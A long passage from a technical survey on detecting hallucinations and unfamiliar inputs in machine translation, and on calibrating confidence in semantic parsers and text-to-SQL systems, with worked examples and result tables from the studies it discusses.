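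Dale and colleagues got still better results from a model that represents sentences in different languages as vectors, so that sentences with similar meanings lie close together. "The staff were very friendly and helpful" lies far from a source sentence about opening windows, however high a probability the translation model gave it. Like COMET-QE, this detector uses an outside model and needs no reference translation. It detects hallucinations by directly testing whether the translation means the same thing as the source.

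## Can a translation system tell that an input is unlike its training data?

Translation systems hallucinate far more often on unfamiliar text, so recognising it automatically would be useful. Log-probability often fails to identify such text, although it is one of the better simple scores for finding bad translations. Researchers have tried two main alternatives that need no labelled errors. One compares the translations a model produces when random parts of it are switched off. The other measures how far the model's internal representation of a sentence is from those of its training sentences.

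### Dutch sentences in a German–English system

Xiao and colleagues trained a Transformer on 4.6 million German–English sentence pairs, then gave it 3,000 German news sentences mixed with 3,000 Dutch ones. They compared BLEU variance with beam score, which is the length-corrected log-probability of the ordinary translation, and with sequence probability, which is the probability of that translation averaged over several dropout runs.

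The system turned much of the Dutch into nonsense that changed from run to run. For a Dutch sentence about debtor countries regaining their competitiveness, one run produced "debitenlands" and another "debdebdebdebdebits". The BLEU variance was 8,617 on a scale that ends at 9,000. For a German sentence about a pilot project in Nevada, every run gave the same translation, so the BLEU variance was zero.

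Sentence length does not explain the difference between German and Dutch. When Xiao and colleagues grouped the sentences by length, the average BLEU variance ranged from 1,503 to 2,794 for German and from 4,772 to 7,043 for Dutch, so every Dutch group averaged higher than every German group. A histogram of the scores showed a separate cluster for each language, but they did not report an AUROC.

The main evidence was the performance-retention curve, which plots the BLEU of the remaining translations as the most uncertain ones are removed. On the mixed set of German and Dutch sentences, BLEU variance beat both other scores by a large margin. The half of the sentences with the lowest BLEU variance had almost the same curve as the German sentences alone, so most of the Dutch sentences must have been in the other half.

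These curves are slightly hard to compare because BLEU variance is paired with a different translation from the other two scores, so a curve can be higher because its translations are better. Deleting translations at random gives a baseline for checking the ranking itself. On the German news, the 20% of translations with the lowest BLEU variance scored 42.9 BLEU, compared with 32.1 for a random 20%.

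In a second experiment with a milder shift, Xiao and colleagues trained a system on only 284,000 sentence pairs of news commentary and tested it on news and on the proceedings of the European Parliament. BLEU variance was again clearly the best score, but it was best on both test sets, so its advantage did not depend on the change of subject. The small training set is a more likely explanation. In English–German tests on familiar news, the three scores performed about equally when the system had learned from 4.6 million pairs, with beam score slightly ahead, but BLEU variance was much better when they cut the training data to 50,000 or 100,000 pairs. A model trained on so little data has more left to learn, and disagreement between runs is meant to detect this.

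In Malinin and Gales's tests, by contrast, BLEU variance was among the weakest scores for foreign text, probably mainly because their models mostly copied foreign sentences. Xiao and colleagues' system tried to translate the Dutch, perhaps because it resembles German, and failed in a different way each time. The two studies also translated in opposite directions, and Xiao and colleagues compared dropout runs of a single model, while Malinin and Gales compared ten separately trained models. Neither study tested which of these differences mattered.

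Harmless changes of wording also raised the BLEU variance of some familiar sentences. A German sentence meaning that vegan dishes are for everyone scored 3,122, above the average for German sentences of any length. This was mostly because the translations varied between "basically" and "essentially", or some added a word such as "available".

### Measuring distance from the training data

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, used a method that needs only one run of one model. It uses the vectors that a Transformer computes for each token while translating. In their English–French system, the encoder, which reads the source sentence, produced a vector of 512 numbers for each token. Averaging these vectors gives one vector that represents the whole sentence.

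They computed this point for 100,000 training sentences and fitted a Gaussian distribution to the results. The Gaussian has a mean μ, which is the centre of the points, and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely they spread in each direction. The distance of a new sentence z from the training data is then:

MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to differences in directions where the training sentences vary less.

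But some directions vary a lot in all text, and a sentence can be extreme in one of them without belonging to an unfamiliar subject. Ren and colleagues therefore fitted a second Gaussian to 100,000 sentences from ParaCrawl, a broad collection of translated web pages, and subtracted the distance to this background:

RMD(z) = MD(z) − MD₀(z)

The result is the relative Mahalanobis distance. A positive value suggests that the sentence fits the background better than it fits the training data, and a negative value suggests the opposite.

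Suppose, for example, that each sentence is represented by two numbers. The training sentences are centred on (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 3 in the first number and 1 in the second. The background sentences are centred on (0, 2), with standard deviations of 3 and 2. The two numbers vary independently, so each distance is the sum of the squared differences from the centre, with each difference divided by its standard deviation before squaring.

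| Sentence | Distance to training data | Distance to background | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, at (3, 0) | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | −1 |
| B, at (0, 3) | 0 + 9 = 9 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 8.75 |
| C, at (9, 0) | 9 + 0 = 9 | 9 + 1 = 10 | −1 |

A and B are the same Euclidean distance from the training centre, but only B is unusual for the training data. C has the same Mahalanobis distance as B, but it is just as unusual for the background, so its relative distance is low. This correction can miss unfamiliar inputs. A sentence at (90, 0) would be unlike anything in either collection, yet its relative distance would also be −1.

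The same calculation works on the translation, using vectors from the decoder, which writes the output. Ren and colleagues fitted the training Gaussian to human translations and the background Gaussian to the model's own translations of web text, so the flaws in the model's translations help mark an output as unfamiliar. Ren and colleagues also tried a simple classifier trained to tell training vectors from background vectors. The relative distance would reduce to such a classifier if both Gaussians had the same covariance matrix.

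### Perplexity against distance

Ren and colleagues compared these distances with perplexity, which is e raised to the negative of the average log-probability per token. For example, an average of −0.36 gives a perplexity of 1.43. Perplexity ranks translations by confidence in the same order as length-normalised log-probability, but a high perplexity means low confidence.

The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, for distinguishing each collection from sentences held out from the training data. Both distances use the encoder's vectors. The last column gives the translations' average score on BLEURT, a neural metric that rates quality from 0 to 1 by comparison with human references. Translations of the held-out sentences averaged 0.674.

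| English text | Perplexity | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Translation quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 2014 | 57.0 | 53.4 | 79.8 | 0.731 |
| News discussions, 2015 | 49.4 | 67.0 | 86.3 | 0.671 |
| Legal | 39.2 | 51.1 | 38.9 | 0.781 |
| Medical | 36.3 | 70.4 | 84.0 | 0.643 |
| Koran | 65.7 | 73.7 | 95.7 | 0.491 |
| Information technology | 34.3 | 82.8 | 95.9 | 0.588 |
| Film subtitles | 35.9 | 90.0 | 96.9 | 0.552 |
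| Reddit comments | 63.3 | 66.8 | 94.3 | 0.565 |

Perplexity did worse than guessing on medical text, technical text and subtitles, because the model tended to assign higher word probabilities when translating them than when translating familiar sentences. The likely reason is that perplexity depends on how predictable a translation's wording is, and short or formulaic text can be predictable even when it is new to the model. COMET, the quality estimator that was poor at finding hallucinations, also did little better than guessing on most of the collections.

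Subtracting the background distance improved detection a lot, especially on Reddit comments, where the AUROC rose from 66.8% to 94.3%. The choice of background mattered less. When Ren and colleagues replaced ParaCrawl with sentences from C4, another large collection of web text, the AUROC was 95.3% on Reddit comments and 81.1% on medical text. The classifier performed about as well as the relative distance.

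Ren and colleagues compared their method with Monte Carlo dropout only on a second task, summarisation, where they gave a model trained on BBC articles other kinds of text. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, ten dropout runs gave an AUROC of 49.7%, compared with 95.8% for the relative distance of the output. The dropout score was an average of perplexities, so the test provides little evidence about measures of disagreement between runs. The translation experiments used only English input, so they don't show whether the relative distance would detect French or German sentences.

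### Why legal text looked familiar

No method detected the legal text. The highest AUROC was about 51%, and most legal sentences scored as more similar to the training data than the held-out sentences did under the relative distance.

To find out why, Ren and colleagues took 1,000 sentences from each collection and calculated the percentage of their distinct words that also appeared in a sample of the training data. They did the same for sequences of two, three and four words, then took the geometric mean of the four percentages.

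| Text | Single words shared, % | Combined overlap, % |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar held-out sentences | 45.4 | 8.3 |
| Legal | 48.8 | 7.7 |
| News, 2014 | 39.0 | 4.9 |
| Medical | 33.5 | 4.3 |
| Koran | 32.6 | 2.8 |
| Film subtitles | 38.6 | 2.8 |
| Reddit comments | 31.4 | 2.5 |

The legal sentences shared more words with the training data than the familiar test sentences did, and almost as many longer phrases. They were also translated better than any other collection. Legal text therefore counted as out-of-distribution mainly because it came from a different source. A detector that flagged it would have scored better on this benchmark but been less useful in practice.

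The share of individual words that also appear in the training data does not fully explain the detectors' results. This share was almost the same for the subtitles and the 2014 news, but the AUROC was 96.9% for subtitles and 79.8% for news. The subtitles had fewer longer phrases in common with the training data, so the way words combine probably matters too.

### What an average can hide

Averaging a sentence's token vectors can remove the evidence that the sentence is unusual. *AP-OOD* illustrates this with sentences of two tokens. Each familiar sentence has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each unfamiliar sentence has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of sentence have an average near (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them.

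The proposed solution is attention pooling, which gives some tokens more weight than others. The detector learns a direction w and takes its dot product with each token vector. A softmax turns these dot products into weights, and the detector then takes the weighted average of the same dot products.

With w = (1, 1), the familiar tokens have products of 2 and −2. The softmax gives them weights of about 0.98 and 0.02, so their weighted average is 1.93. The unfamiliar tokens both have a product of 0, so their weighted average is 0. The squared difference between the two averages is 3.7, whereas plain averaging gave no difference. The full method learns many such directions and adds up the squared differences. If every token gets equal weight, the method can reproduce the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

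This helped much more with summaries than with translations. *AP-OOD* reports the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Compared with the previous best method, that share fell from 27.8% to 4.7% for news summarisation, but only from 77.1% to 70.4% for English–French translation. These figures come from a version that uses no background data, so they do not show whether attention pooling is better than the relative distance.

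Other later detectors are closer to one of the two earlier approaches. Vazhentsev and colleagues' density methods also use internal vectors, while Darrin and Piantanida's RainProof uses the model's output probabilities.

### Withholding translations that are likely to be bad

In selective generation, a system answers only when a score suggests that its output will be good. Ren and colleagues tested whether perplexity and relative distance work better for this purpose together than separately.

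Their simplest method adds the two percentile ranks. Suppose one sentence has a higher perplexity than 30% of the inputs and a greater distance than 90% of them, for a total of 120. Another is at 60% and 40%, for a total of 100. The system would withhold the first sentence's translation before the second's. This method needs no quality ratings, yet a linear regression fitted to quality scores for 10% of the data did no better.

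They measured how well each score agreed with BLEURT using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. It is the share of all translation pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so a τ of 0.30 means 65% of pairs are in the right order if there are no ties. The table uses the input version of the relative distance.

| English text | Perplexity | Relative distance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
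| Familiar held-out sentences | 0.309 | 0.147 | 0.321 |
| Legal | 0.389 | 0.197 | 0.382 |
| Medical | 0.224 | 0.013 | 0.230 |
| Koran | 0.222 | −0.071 | 0.161 |
| Information technology | 0.225 | −0.060 | 0.154 |
| Film subtitles | 0.227 | 0.098 | 0.261 |
| Reddit comments | 0.341 | 0.083 | 0.354 |
| All ten collections together | 0.286 | 0.195 | 0.361 |

Across all the text, the combination ordered about 68% of pairs correctly, compared with 64% for perplexity. It also did slightly better than COMET (τ = 0.336), which requires a separate network trained on human ratings.

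Distance helps mainly by separating one collection from another. Within a single collection it is a weak guide to which translations are good, and adding it made the ranking worse on the Koran and on technical text. The combination would therefore help a service that receives a mixture of subjects more than one whose input is all of the same unfamiliar kind.

Ren and colleagues also plotted the average quality of the remaining translations as the system withheld more of them. Perplexity was the better single score until about 65% of the translations had been withheld, and distance was better after that. The combination was best at almost every point, but its overall lead was small, with an area under the curve of 0.647, compared with 0.644 for COMET and 0.627 for perplexity. The translations it withheld first came mostly from the Koran, Reddit and subtitles, and those it kept longest came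 from the legal and familiar collections.

A summarization model produced a clearer example of output that a system should withhold. Given an article about a man who fled from the police into a creek, the model, which was trained on BBC news, wrote only "All images are copyrighted." Human raters gave this summary the lowest possible score, and the combination of perplexity and distance ranked it among the worst outputs.

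### Can a distant sentence still be translated well?

A system can translate a sentence well even when it is unlike the training data. The relative distance separated the 2014 news sentences from familiar text fairly well, yet their translations had a higher average BLEURT score than those of the familiar text (0.731 against 0.674). The familiar text scored slightly higher on BLEU (41.8 against 39.8), but neither metric suggests that the news translations should have been withheld. The news discussions were even easier to detect, and their translations were about as good as those of the familiar text.

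So distance alone is a poor reason to reject a translation. A large distance is more useful as a warning, because the four collections that were easiest to detect also had the worst translations on average. Some of their translations were still good, and perplexity was better at finding those. Combining the two scores reduces the harm from false alarms, since a distant sentence can still pass if its perplexity is low. However, the combined score will still reject some good translations, and it might pass a hallucination that has low perplexity.

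### The Shifts benchmark

Tests that only measure how well a detector separates two collections of text do not measure how well the system translates them. In *Shifts*, Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) proposed measuring robustness and uncertainty together. A good system should either translate unfamiliar text well or assign high uncertainty to the translations it gets wrong.

In August 2021, OATML, a research group at the University of Oxford, announced a competition based on this idea in *Introducing the Shifts Challenge*. The competition covered weather prediction, vehicle movement and English–Russian translation. OATML noted that most earlier benchmarks relied on artificial changes, such as blurring an image, which are unlike the shifts that occur in deployment.

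Entrants in the translation track trained their systems on 62 million sentence pairs, mostly from parliaments and news. The final test combined 3,000 sentences from Global Voices, a news service, with 3,063 from Reddit. The Reddit sentences contained slang, spelling mistakes, missing punctuation and emojis. Professional editors corrected the mistakes before translators wrote the Russian references, but the systems received the uncorrected text.

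The competition scored each translation with GLEU, a variant of BLEU designed for single sentences, and defined its error as 100 minus the GLEU score. If a system returned several candidates, it had to give each one a confidence, and the score was the average weighted by these confidences. The organisers then replaced translations with perfect ones, starting with the most uncertain, and measured the area under the resulting rejection curve, where a smaller area is better.

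A system can reduce this area by translating better or by ranking its errors better. Suppose one system makes errors of 80, 60 and 40 on three sentences and ranks them perfectly. Its average error falls from 60 to 33.3, 13.3 and 0 as its translations are replaced one by one, for an area of 25.6. Another system makes errors of 60, 40 and 20 but ranks them in reverse. Its average error falls from 40 to 33.3, 20 and 0, for an area of 24.4. The second system has the smaller area even though its uncertainty scores rank errors worse than random scores would.

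The organisers' own baseline, an ensemble of three large Transformers, showed the same effect, scoring 30.1 BLEU on the news and 21.5 on Reddit.

| System | Average error | Area with a random ranking | Actual area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 73.2 | 36.6 | 34.8 |
| Ensemble of three | 72.8 | 36.4 | 34.6 |

A random ranking gives an area equal to half the average error, so the uncertainty scores reduced the area by only about 1.8 points for each system. The ensemble's slightly smaller area came almost entirely from its better translations.

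The baseline's uncertainty score, the negative log-likelihood averaged over five candidates, detected Reddit text better than perplexity had in Ren and colleagues' experiments. Probability scores therefore do not always fail, even on the same kind of text. The ensemble's AUROC was 80.1% on the final test but 69.3% on an earlier development set that also combined news with Reddit comments, so the result depends a good deal on the chosen collections. In both tests, the Reddit sentences were about a third shorter than the news sentences, which may have affected the scores.

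Detecting the Reddit text did not count towards the ranking of entrants. Yandex Research's *Machine Translation*, which gives the track's rules, lists the AUROC only as additional information. According to Yandex Research's *Outcomes of the Shifts Challenge*, fifty participants took part in the development phase across the three tracks, and 17 teams and individuals went on to the final evaluation. The translation track had no winner because no entry beat the baseline. This is weak evidence about uncertainty methods, because an entry with better uncertainty scores could still have lost if its translations were slightly worse.

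## Can a semantic parser tell when its program is wrong?

A reader can often work around a clumsy translation, but a computer executes whatever program it receives, even if that means changing a flight when the traveller wanted a different seat. A wrong database query is harder to notice than a changed flight. If a manager asks how many customers ordered something in May and the query counts orders instead, the database might return 412 instead of 287. The manager can't tell from the number that it is wrong, and many people who use such systems can't read the query.

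Programs are easier to label right or wrong than translations, but both of the usual methods can mislabel them. Exact match marks `x < 5 AND x > 0` wrong if the reference is `x > 0 AND x < 5`. Comparing the programs' results avoids this, but it accepts a query that wrongly counts orders instead of customers if every customer ordered exactly once in May. Lee, Gottschlich and Roth (2021) call such programs spurious in *Toward Code Generation*.

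A test suite catches more wrong queries than a single database does. It runs the parser's query and the reference query on several databases with the same tables but different contents, and accepts the parser's query only if the results always agree. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, measured the difference on Spider, a popular collection of questions about many databases. On the single databases supplied with Spider, the reference queries for 688 pairs of different questions returned identical results. Only about three of those pairs still matched under the test suite.

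### Combining several signals

Researchers had hardly studied confidence in semantic parsing before Dong and colleagues did in 2018. They used IFTTT, which contains short automation rules such as "email me if the window opens", and DJANGO, which pairs descriptions with lines of Python. Their parser matched the reference exactly on 53.7% of the DJANGO test examples. Exact matches are rare on IFTTT because the data is so noisy, so they measured overlap with the reference instead, and the parser's F1 score was 50.1%.

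They computed three groups of signals for each program:

- **Model uncertainty.** They ran the parser 30 times with Monte Carlo dropout and measured the variance of the program's probability. They also did this with small amounts of Gaussian noise in place of dropout. The group includes the ordinary log-probability, the perplexity and the lowest token probability.
- **Data uncertainty.** A language model trained on the training requests gave the probability of the new request. A second signal counted the words that the training data lacked.
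- **Input uncertainty.** For an ambiguous request, several programs may have similar probabilities. Dong and colleagues measured the variance among the ten best candidates, which is low if "9 am" and "9 pm" score 0.45 and 0.44, and the entropy of the parser's predictions.

Dong and colleagues combined the signals into one confidence score using boosted trees, a series of small decision trees, each built to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. They trained the trees on held-out examples because a parser's behaviour on its training examples is a poor guide to its behaviour on new ones.

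The table gives the rank correlation between confidence and F1, which on DJANGO is the same as being right or wrong.

| Confidence score | IFTTT | DJANGO |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the program | 0.477 | 0.694 |
| All three groups of signals | 0.625 | 0.793 |
| Without model uncertainty | 0.595 | 0.759 |
| Without data uncertainty | 0.610 | 0.787 |
| Without input uncertainty | 0.608 | 0.785 |

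Removing the data signals had the smallest effect, by a narrow margin. Dong and colleagues attribute this to test requests that mostly resembled the training data, so the result is little evidence of how useful these signals would be on unfamiliar requests.

Much of the improvement seems to come from disturbing the network. By itself, the dropout variance had a correlation of 0.59 on IFTTT and the noise signal had 0.78 on DJANGO, both close to the full model's figures. The count of unknown words had only 0.27 on each. Dong and colleagues also found that the average log-probability per token, which they call perplexity, had correlations of 0.48 on IFTTT and 0.64 on DJANGO, lower than the 0.59 and 0.76 for the dropout variance. Fomicheva and colleagues later found the opposite in translation, where the variance across dropout runs predicted quality much worse than the average log-probability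 did.

### Which words caused the uncertainty?

A warning is more useful if it points to the part of the request that caused the problem. Dong and colleagues passed the dropout variance of each output token backwards through the network. At each step, the method divides a unit's uncertainty among the units that feed it, in proportion to the absolute size of their contributions. If a unit has an uncertainty of 0.6 and receives contributions of 2 and −1, its inputs get 0.4 and 0.2. A word's score is the sum of the shares that reach its vector.

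Nobody knows which words make a network uncertain, so Dong and colleagues built a reference ranking by adding noise to one word's vector at a time and measuring how much the program's probability varied. On DJANGO, the two words their method scored highest overlapped with the top two in the reference ranking by 77.0%, compared with 63.7% for a method based on attention weights. On IFTTT, the figures were 60.8% and 52.5%.

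With four words instead of two, the overlap was about 79% on both datasets, but overlap can be high by chance when a description is short. One DJANGO description, "start is an integer 0.", has only six tokens including the full stop, so four tokens chosen at random would overlap with the key by 67% on average.

The key also measures how sensitive the parser is to each word, and the most sensitive word may not be the one a user should rephrase. The key is produced in almost the same way as the scores it is supposed to check, so the two agree partly because of how the key is made. A better test would have been to show people the highlighted words and see whether they could correct their requests.

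### Calibration on four datasets

A developer who wants the parser to ask for help whenever its confidence is below 80% needs that confidence to be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the programs given 80% confidence are correct. *Calibrated Interpretation* (Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme, 2022) measured calibration on two kinds of parsing. SMCalFlow and TreeDST contain dialogues with a digital assistant and have more than 100,000 training examples each. Spider and CoSQL contain questions that the parser must turn into SQL, the standard language for database queries, and have about 7,000 training examples each.

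They fine-tuned several sizes of two pretrained Transformers, T5 and BART. On the assistant data, they also tested MISO, a parser that builds the program as a graph. They did not fine-tune Codegen, a family of language models trained on code, and gave it only five examples in its prompt.

To measure token calibration, they gave each model the correct beginning of the program. In translation, calibration errors had been much smaller with this method than when the model continued its own output, so the token figures may understate the error. For whole programs, they let each model generate its own output and used the lowest token probability as its confidence.

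Most tokens in a program are brackets and keywords, which are easy to predict, so averaging the token probabilities can hide one doubtful column name. Using the lowest probability avoids this. On SMCalFlow, BART-large's expected calibration error was 6.2% with the lowest probability and 16.9% with the average. For MISO, the choice made almost no difference (5.6% and 5.5%). This fits the explanation, since MISO doesn't predict brackets.

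Most models were fairly well calibrated on the assistant data but badly overconfident on SQL. The smallest T5 had a token calibration error of 1.3% on SMCalFlow and 7.6% on Spider. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme looked for the cause in several places:

- **Amount of training data.** With SMCalFlow cut to the size of Spider, the smallest T5's error rose only to 2.4%.
- **Unfamiliar requests.** They measured unfamiliarity by a separate language model's perplexity on the request. On SMCalFlow, accuracy and confidence fell together as requests became less familiar. On Spider, accuracy fell slightly while confidence rose.
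- **Difficulty of the program.** The calibration error for Spider's hardest queries was about twice that for its easiest.
- **The label.** The models were less overconfident when the test suite decided which queries were right, so exact match had exaggerated the problem.

Model size had no consistent effect on calibration. Larger T5 models were better calibrated on the assistant data, but the larger BART model was worse. Codegen had higher errors than the fine-tuned models. Its errors grew with size up to 6 billion parameters, then fell slightly at 16 billion.

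Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme also used confidence to divide the assistant test sets into easy and hard examples. An example counted as hard if MISO, BART-large or T5-large gave it a confidence below about 0.85, the cutoff for the lowest quarter of their scores. On SMCalFlow, 40% of the examples were hard, and the three models got 53 to 63% of those right, compared with 96% of the easy ones. The gap was smaller on TreeDST, where they got 80 to 85% of the hard examples and 94 to 99% of the easy ones right. Since these models' confidence determined which examples counted as hard, those examples may be less difficult for a different model.

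### Asking the user to confirm

A system can ask the user about a doubtful program instead of executing or rejecting it outright. In *Did You Mean...?* (Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme, 2023), a second model turns the program back into an English request, and the user confirms or rejects this paraphrase before the program runs. Answering yes or no takes the user less effort than rewording the request.

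The test used 100 of MISO's SMCalFlow programs with confidence below 0.6. Three people judged each paraphrase, and the majority decided. The threshold of 0.40 in the second row gave the best F1 on the whole validation set.

| Policy | Executed | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execute every program | 100 | 33 | 67 |
| Reject programs below 0.40 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| Ask, then execute the original program | 68 | 31 | 37 |
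| Ask, then parse the paraphrase and execute that | 68 | 40 | 28 |

The threshold prevented 76% of the wrong executions but also blocked about half of the right programs. Asking users to confirm a paraphrase of the program recovered 31 of the 33 right programs, but the users also confirmed 37 of the 67 wrong ones. A paraphrase can leave out the detail that makes a program wrong, and two different programs can have paraphrases that mean the same thing to a reader. Parsing the confirmed paraphrase instead of the original request removed some of these errors, perhaps because the paraphrase had no typos or odd wording.

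The last policy is probably the best of the four for a calendar, but the plain threshold is safer for a robot whose actions are irreversible, because it results in 16 wrong executions instead of 28.

Offering a list of up to ten paraphrases worked no better. In a separate sample of 100 programs, users rewrote seven requests and chose from the list for the other 93. Their choices corrected five wrong programs but replaced four correct ones with wrong ones.

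### Do token probabilities still find errors in SQL?

Large language models now write most SQL in this research, and many are available only through services that hide their internal states. The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) divides confidence methods for these models into three groups, which use agreement between sampled queries, token probabilities, or the results of executing the query.

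*Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models* (Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei, 2025) compared methods of all three kinds on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek 6.7B and Qwen2.5. It also proposed a score that uses SQL's rules to ignore tokens that cannot change the result, such as optional keywords, and to add the probabilities of equivalent tokens. For example, if a model gives `SELECT` a probability of 0.6 and `select` 0.4, the score treats them as one token with a probability of 1.0.

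The table gives the range of AUROCs (in per cent) across the four models for separating right queries from wrong ones. The BIRD benchmark is newer than Spider and has longer queries.

| Confidence score | Spider | BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens, product of probabilities | 63–77 | 68–72 |
| All tokens, average probability | 58–68 | 74–77 |
| SQL-aware, product | 65–80 | 71–81 |
| SQL-aware, average | 58–69 | 78–83 |
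| Share of sampled queries with the same result | 63–72 | 66–76 |
| Model's stated confidence from 0 to 100 | 55–56 | 56–58 |

Token probabilities therefore still rank errors better than chance, and better than the model's stated confidence does. As with transcripts and translations, the correction for length matters, because the product of the token probabilities works better on Spider's short queries and their average works better on BIRD's long ones. A developer would have to know which kind of query to expect to choose between them. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) cites a similar result from a 2024 study by Ramachandran and Sarawagi, in which rescaling the probability of the whole query worked better than prompting a model to check itself.

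*What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (Richardson, 2026) reports weaker results on 800 BIRD questions. The average log-probability of GPT-4o-mini's queries had an AUROC of 66.9%, and agreement between the results of sampled queries had one of 61.3%. Entezari Maleki and colleagues had reported about 75% and 76% for similar scores with the same model and benchmark. Both kinds of score were lower in Richardson's test, so the difference probably comes from the choice of questions or the prompts. Whether a query ran and returned rows predicted correctness no better than chance, with an AUROC of exactly 50%.

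A separate model that read the question and the query did better. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had AUROCs of 77.0% and 77.6% as judges, and combining them raised the AUROC to 82.2% because they made different mistakes. Asking GPT-4o-mini to revise its own query and report its confidence helped much less. It reported a confidence of at least 0.9 for 99% of the revised queries, but only 46.8% of them were right.

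Even the best detector missed many errors. When Richardson set a threshold for a target error rate of 30%, the two judges together answered 27% of the questions and got 24% of those wrong. All of these models were well behind the strongest available by late 2026, so the figures do not show how newer models would perform.

### Databases absent from training

A company can train its own detector if it has labelled queries for its databases. Richardson trained four such detectors on 6,400 labelled queries. Their AUROCs were 77 to 80% on databases used in training and 66 to 67% on databases left out. Using a larger model or adding Spider's databases to the training data did not close the gap.

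Part of that drop may come from how the scores were calculated. For the unfamiliar databases, Richardson computed an AUROC for each database and averaged them. GPT-4o, which received no training for this task, scored 77.0% on all the questions together but 71.0% when its scores were averaged across databases. It still beat every trained detector on unfamiliar databases, though by much less than the headline figures suggest.

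In *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, Somov and Tutubalina (2025) studied what a user loses when a detector rejects queries. For T5 and Llama 3, they scored each query by its highest token entropy. For GPT-4, whose full token distribution was not available, they used the average log-probability. They fitted two bell curves to these scores, one for correct queries and one for incorrect queries, and rejected a query if its score fitted the curve for incorrect queries better.

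The table compares results on two datasets. One is a version of Spider whose test databases do not appear in training. The other is EHRSQL, a set of questions about hospital records, where the database does not change between training and testing but some questions have no answer in it. All figures are percentages, and "right" means the share of all questions that got a correct query.

| Model | New databases: right before rejection | Errors caught | Right after rejection | Hospital records: right before rejection | Errors caught | Right after rejection |
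|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 3 billion parameters | 70.9 | 81.6 | 26.5 | 71.2 | 91.9 | 62.6 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 73.1 | 75.6 | 28.2 | 64.0 | 68.8 | 50.9 |
| GPT-4 | 76.5 | 98.2 | 18.8 | 54.2 | 79.3 | 43.7 |

On new databases, the detector caught most of the errors but discarded more than half of the correct queries, even though Somov and Tutubalina had fitted the curves to examples from the same databases. On hospital records, it discarded a far smaller share of correct queries. T5's result on new databases varied widely between training runs, and GPT-4 used a different score, so the table doesn't reliably show which model is best.

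The standard version of Spider also tests parsers on new databases. This may help explain the overconfidence that Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme found on it, though they did not attribute it to the new databases.

Somov and Tutubalina found no clear relation between T5's confidence in its wrong queries and the length of those queries or the number of tables and columns they used. They had expected confidence to fall as these increased.

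### A guarantee is only as good as its labels

Some recent systems use conformal risk control to guarantee a limit on wrong answers. This method sets the threshold using a sample of labelled questions. With a 10% limit, the system should return wrong answers to at most 10% of all questions on average, where abstentions don't count as wrong. The guarantee holds only if new questions come from the same distribution as the sample, so it does not cover a new kind of database.

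Liu and colleagues found that the guarantee can fail even without a shift, because it depends on which queries in the sample are labeled as wrong. They drew 50 queries for each of 508 Spider questions, grouped the queries that returned the same result, and used the largest group's share of the queries as the confidence. They set the threshold for a 10% limit, judging which answers were right by the single database supplied with each question.

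Two SQL experts, who did not know the automatic labels, judged that two models returned wrong answers to 20.0% and 17.2% of the questions, about twice the promised limit.

The stricter test suite does not solve the problem. The experts judged that 15 to 18% of the answers it accepted were wrong, but that only 36 to 37% of the answers it rejected were wrong. Many of the rejected answers were based on a reasonable reading of a vague question or differed from a reference query that was itself faulty. Liu and colleagues estimate that 17.5% of the questions have a faulty reference query.

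The choice of label also distorts comparisons between confidence scores. In all 16 combinations of score and model, scores based on grouping looked better when the same databases supplied both the groups and the labels. Ueffing and Ney ran into the same problem in 2007, when each of their word-level measures did best under its own definition of an error. Scores based on token probabilities use no database and so got no such advantage, but the best of them still beat agreement between results on every model in Entezari Maleki and colleagues' tests.

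## Can a semantic parser recognise a request it was not trained to handle?

An air-travel assistant that has no way to represent seats should always refuse "Change my seat to 23A". But it should refuse a new combination of familiar parts only if its parser gets the request wrong. Suppose the assistant learned from "Cancel my flight to SFO" and "Find the cheapest flight to Boston", and a traveller says "Cancel the cheapest flight to Boston". This request has a correct program, and the parser may well produce it.

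### Requests just outside the domain

Ferguson and colleagues (2018) studied domain-adjacent requests, assuming that a developer has examples only of requests the parser can handle. Their detector turns each request into a vector and measures its distance from the training requests.

The simplest vector for a sentence is the average of its word vectors. But most of the words in "Upgrade my flight to SFO with my miles" are typical of air travel, and only "upgrade" suggests a problem. Ferguson and colleagues therefore gave more weight to surprising words. They added up the vectors of the neighbouring words to get an expected vector for each position, then compared it with the actual one:

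weight of a word = 1 − cos(expected vector, actual vector)

If the cosine is 0.9 for "flight" and 0.2 for "upgrade", the weights are 0.1 and 0.8, so "upgrade" counts eight times as much as "flight". The detector flags a request whose average distance from the nearest training requests is above a threshold.

They used air travel as an illustration but tested on Overnight, a collection of questions about eight subjects. In each subject they chose one or two properties, such as a restaurant's star rating or a recipe's preparation time, and removed every training question that needed them. The parser was SEMPRE, from 2013. The table gives, in per cent, the AUROC of three detectors and the parser's accuracy when 20% of the test questions were domain-adjacent. Refusing a domain-adjacent question counts as correct.

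| Subject | AUROC: parser's confidence | AUROC: convolutional network | AUROC: surprising words | Accuracy without a detector | Accuracy with surprising words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | 66.0 | 91.6 | 75.5 | 35.8 | 35.6 |
| Blocks | 73.8 | 65.4 | 82.7 | 29.4 | 37.1 |
| Calendar | 69.7 | 86.2 | 81.7 | 61.7 | 67.9 |
| Housing | 64.8 | 79.2 | 93.3 | 46.1 | 57.0 |
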